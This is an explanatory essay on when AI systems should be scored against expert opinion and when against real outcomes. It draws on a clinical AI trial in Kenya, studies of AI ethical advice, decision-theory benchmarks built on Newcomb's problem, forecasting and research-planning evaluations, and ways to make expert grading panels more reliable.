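*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Expert physicians rated the AI group's work more highly, with the odds of a better rating 1.74 times as high for diagnoses and 1.71 times as high for treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish that the AI reduced treatment failure.

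These results don't show that the experts were wrong. Few patients got worse in either group, and the trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

However, the experts were rating notes that the AI had helped to write, since clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record. An AI trained on the guidelines will tend to make notes look the way guideline-trained experts think they should, whether or not the patient receives better care. The trial found no evidence that the AI changed how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly for patients with fever, although that comparison included only 315 patients.

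The trial's main measure, treatment failure, also relied partly on judgement rather than on outcomes alone. It included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, so physicians had to decide whether some events counted. They did not know which patients' clinicians had used the AI, so any liking for the tool could not affect their decisions.

### Advice from an ethicist and from an AI

A follow-up call can't establish whether ethical advice was correct. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Danica Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

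As the word "perceived" in the title indicates, the study measured how good the advice seemed to its raters, who were members of the public. People may prefer advice because it is right, but also because it is tactful, thorough or close to what they already believe. Developers train language models on human ratings, so we expect the models to be good at producing answers that people rate highly.

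Asking philosophers to do the rating would not solve the problem, because many of them learned standard verdicts on famous cases, as the Warsaw students did, and the AI was trained on those verdicts too. GPT-4o was probably also trained on some of Appiah's columns, so any agreement between its advice and his might come from that training. If their advice differed, nobody could say whose was right without taking an ethical position.

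Experts can still check parts of the advice. If someone asks whether to report a colleague's affair, an ethicist can say whether the answer got the facts wrong, overlooked a promise of secrecy or contradicted itself. Philosophers with different moral theories could agree on those faults while disagreeing about what the person should do.

### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory makes it easier to separate settled questions from disputed ones. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take only the closed box or both boxes. A very accurate predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

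*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) names evidential and causal decision theory as two particularly influential schools. Evidential theorists treat your choice as evidence of what the predictor did. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected winnings are

Closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

so they take only the closed box. Causal theorists reply that your choice cannot change what is already in the box. Whatever it contains, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more. The paper quotes one prominent causal theorist as writing, "I'm convinced that causal decision theory has it right here", and complains that no formal argument accompanied the remark.

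Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Their "capability" questions have an answer that decision theorists of every school should accept, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given case. Their "attitude" questions cover matters on which decision theorists disagree, such as whether to take both boxes. Researchers can therefore score an AI's capability but only describe its attitudes. A developer who asked a panel of causal theorists to mark the attitude questions would mostly be testing whether the AI agreed with causal decision theory.

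*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which uses the dataset to measure how similarly two models reason, gives the example of an attitude question in which two exact copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. An evidential theorist may cooperate, because doing so is evidence that the copy will too, while a causal theorist defects, because defecting gives a better outcome whatever the copy does.

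Another question is whether waking up late causes heart attacks, given a gene that causes both. The paper labels this an attitude question too, but both schools can agree that the gene is responsible. They could disagree about whether someone worried about their heart has a reason to get up early. The label may be a mistake, but it shows why members of both schools should check which questions count as settled.

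Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher capability scores tended to favour evidential decision theory. Under Stanovich and West's understanding/acceptance principle, this would be some evidence for the theory, since the models that understood the problems best were the most likely to accept it. But the models learned to reason about such problems from people's writing. If evidential theorists wrote more of the detailed discussions, the same texts could have produced both the capability and the preference for the theory.

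### Tests scored by results

Scoring an AI against outcomes allows it to get credit for doing better than the experts. Suppose professional forecasters give an event a 70% chance, an AI gives it 90%, and the event happens. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens, so the professionals score 0.3² = 0.09 and the AI scores 0.1² = 0.01, where lower is better. Scoring the AI on how closely it matched the professionals would have penalised it for its more accurate forecast.

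*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. The professionals and the bots may have read the same news and made some of the same mistakes, but both were scored against actual events, so any shared mistakes lowered both scores. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding more AI opinions made the forecasts worse.

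These results apply to questions whose answers become known within a few months. They provide much less evidence about forecasts for the distant future, on which neither people nor bots have had feedback.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used experimental results to measure how well AI systems plan research. In eight machine-learning tasks, the AI under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. The standard for each task was the best attempt by any of the 24 human experts who took part in the study. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could reach the same score with about 43% of the computing time for experiments.

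Opus 5.5 could score well without any expert liking its experiments, but people still chose the tasks and what to measure. The choice of measure affected the findings. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every 3 months, while their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months. *TasteVal* also gives the AI its research problem, so it does not test whether the AI can choose a good one.

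### Tests scored by researchers' opinions

It is harder to score the choice of a research problem by its results. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Claude. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their ratings. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which they had strong opinions. Another researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

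Fable 5 may be worse than people at judging proposals, or it may value different things. The test cannot show which is true, and an AI with better judgement than the researchers would also lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. Keeping only the pairs that drew strong opinions makes the standard more consistent, but it removes the harder choices, where a second opinion would be most useful.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested the same skill by giving AI agents the research literature as it stood in 2025, having them write proposals, and comparing these with what researchers published in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human researchers. This apparent outcome criterion still depends on the tastes of researchers, their reviewers and their funders. An excellent idea that nobody else pursued in 2026 would score badly.

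Suppose a research group gives an AI tasks from its own work, and its staff grade the results by the standard they expect of one another. The staff are the right judges of whether the AI could replace one of them, but when judging whether its research is sound, they might mark down good work for being unlike their own.

In the three studies of research skills, AI did better than experts when experimental results determined the score, and worse when researchers' opinions or choices did. Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks and the models, since picking a problem and planning an experiment are different skills. But scoring AI by its agreement with researchers would produce some of this pattern even if its judgement were as good as theirs.

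### Why expert judgement is still needed

Outcomes are often too slow or too rare to use. The researchers in the Kenyan trial considered measuring deaths and hospital admissions, but learned that detecting a modest difference could take more than 100,000 patients. Some tests would be unethical, such as telling a random half of people with chest pain to stay at home to find out whether an AI is right to send them to hospital. Some of the work that Baig and colleagues want AI to judge concerns the risks of AI systems that do not exist yet.

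Individual outcomes are also a poor guide to whether individual decisions were right. A doctor who rightly withholds antibiotics will sometimes see the patient get worse, and one who prescribes them needlessly will usually see a recovery. An expert can tell these cases apart by reading the doctor's reasons, but not from a follow-up call about how the patient is doing.

A shared textbook can also be a good source. In the example at the start of this section, the textbook was right on 90% of questions, so an AI that contradicted it without good reason would usually be wrong. Physicians who find such contradictions do useful work, even if they are only repeating what clinical trials have already shown.

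### Getting more from a panel

A developer can make expert judgement more informative by choosing experts from rival schools. If causal and evidential decision theorists both reject an AI's answer, the reason is probably not either school's teaching. If only one school rejects it, the question is probably disputed, and the developer should not count the answer as an error.

Blind grading prevents experts from favouring or punishing an answer because an AI wrote it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a related problem, in which a doctor who knows that a first test was positive looks harder for signs of disease in the second. Removing the AI's name may not be enough. In a 2024 study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, 299 American adults rated moral judgements by people and by GPT-4 without knowing the source, but when asked afterwards, they could often tell which was which. An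 editor could put all the answers into a similar style before the experts see them.

The people who write the standard should not also do the grading. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, clinicians reviewed the rubric and graded answers in the same session, so they were not an independent check on the rubric. Two clinicians both approved 93.6% of the criteria, but kappa was close to zero because reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree about that often by chance.

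Experts should give reasons as well as verdicts. A causal theorist who marks an answer wrong "because the choice can't affect the box" has stated a fact that evidential theorists also accept, so the two sides disagree about whether that fact matters. Experts should also be able to say how sure they are. K. Jenniskens and colleagues warn, in an abstract from *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, that making a panel of doctors give yes-or-no diagnoses can bias the estimated accuracy of the test they are helping to assess.

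New cases help show whether the AI is reasoning or repeating a known answer. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right only half the time. Evidential decision theorists would then calculate expected winnings of $500,000 for taking the closed box and $501,000 for taking both, so they would take both, as causal decision theorists do. An AI that still recommends only the closed box on evidential grounds has remembered the famous answer without applying the theory.

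Where some outcomes are known, the developer can use them to test the panel itself. For example, physicians could judge old patient records with the final diagnosis removed, mixed in with cases that nobody can check. The records should be unpublished, so that neither the physicians nor the AI can have read about them. The panel's accuracy on these records is a reasonable guide to how far to trust it on similar cases, but no such records exist for testing a panel of ethicists.
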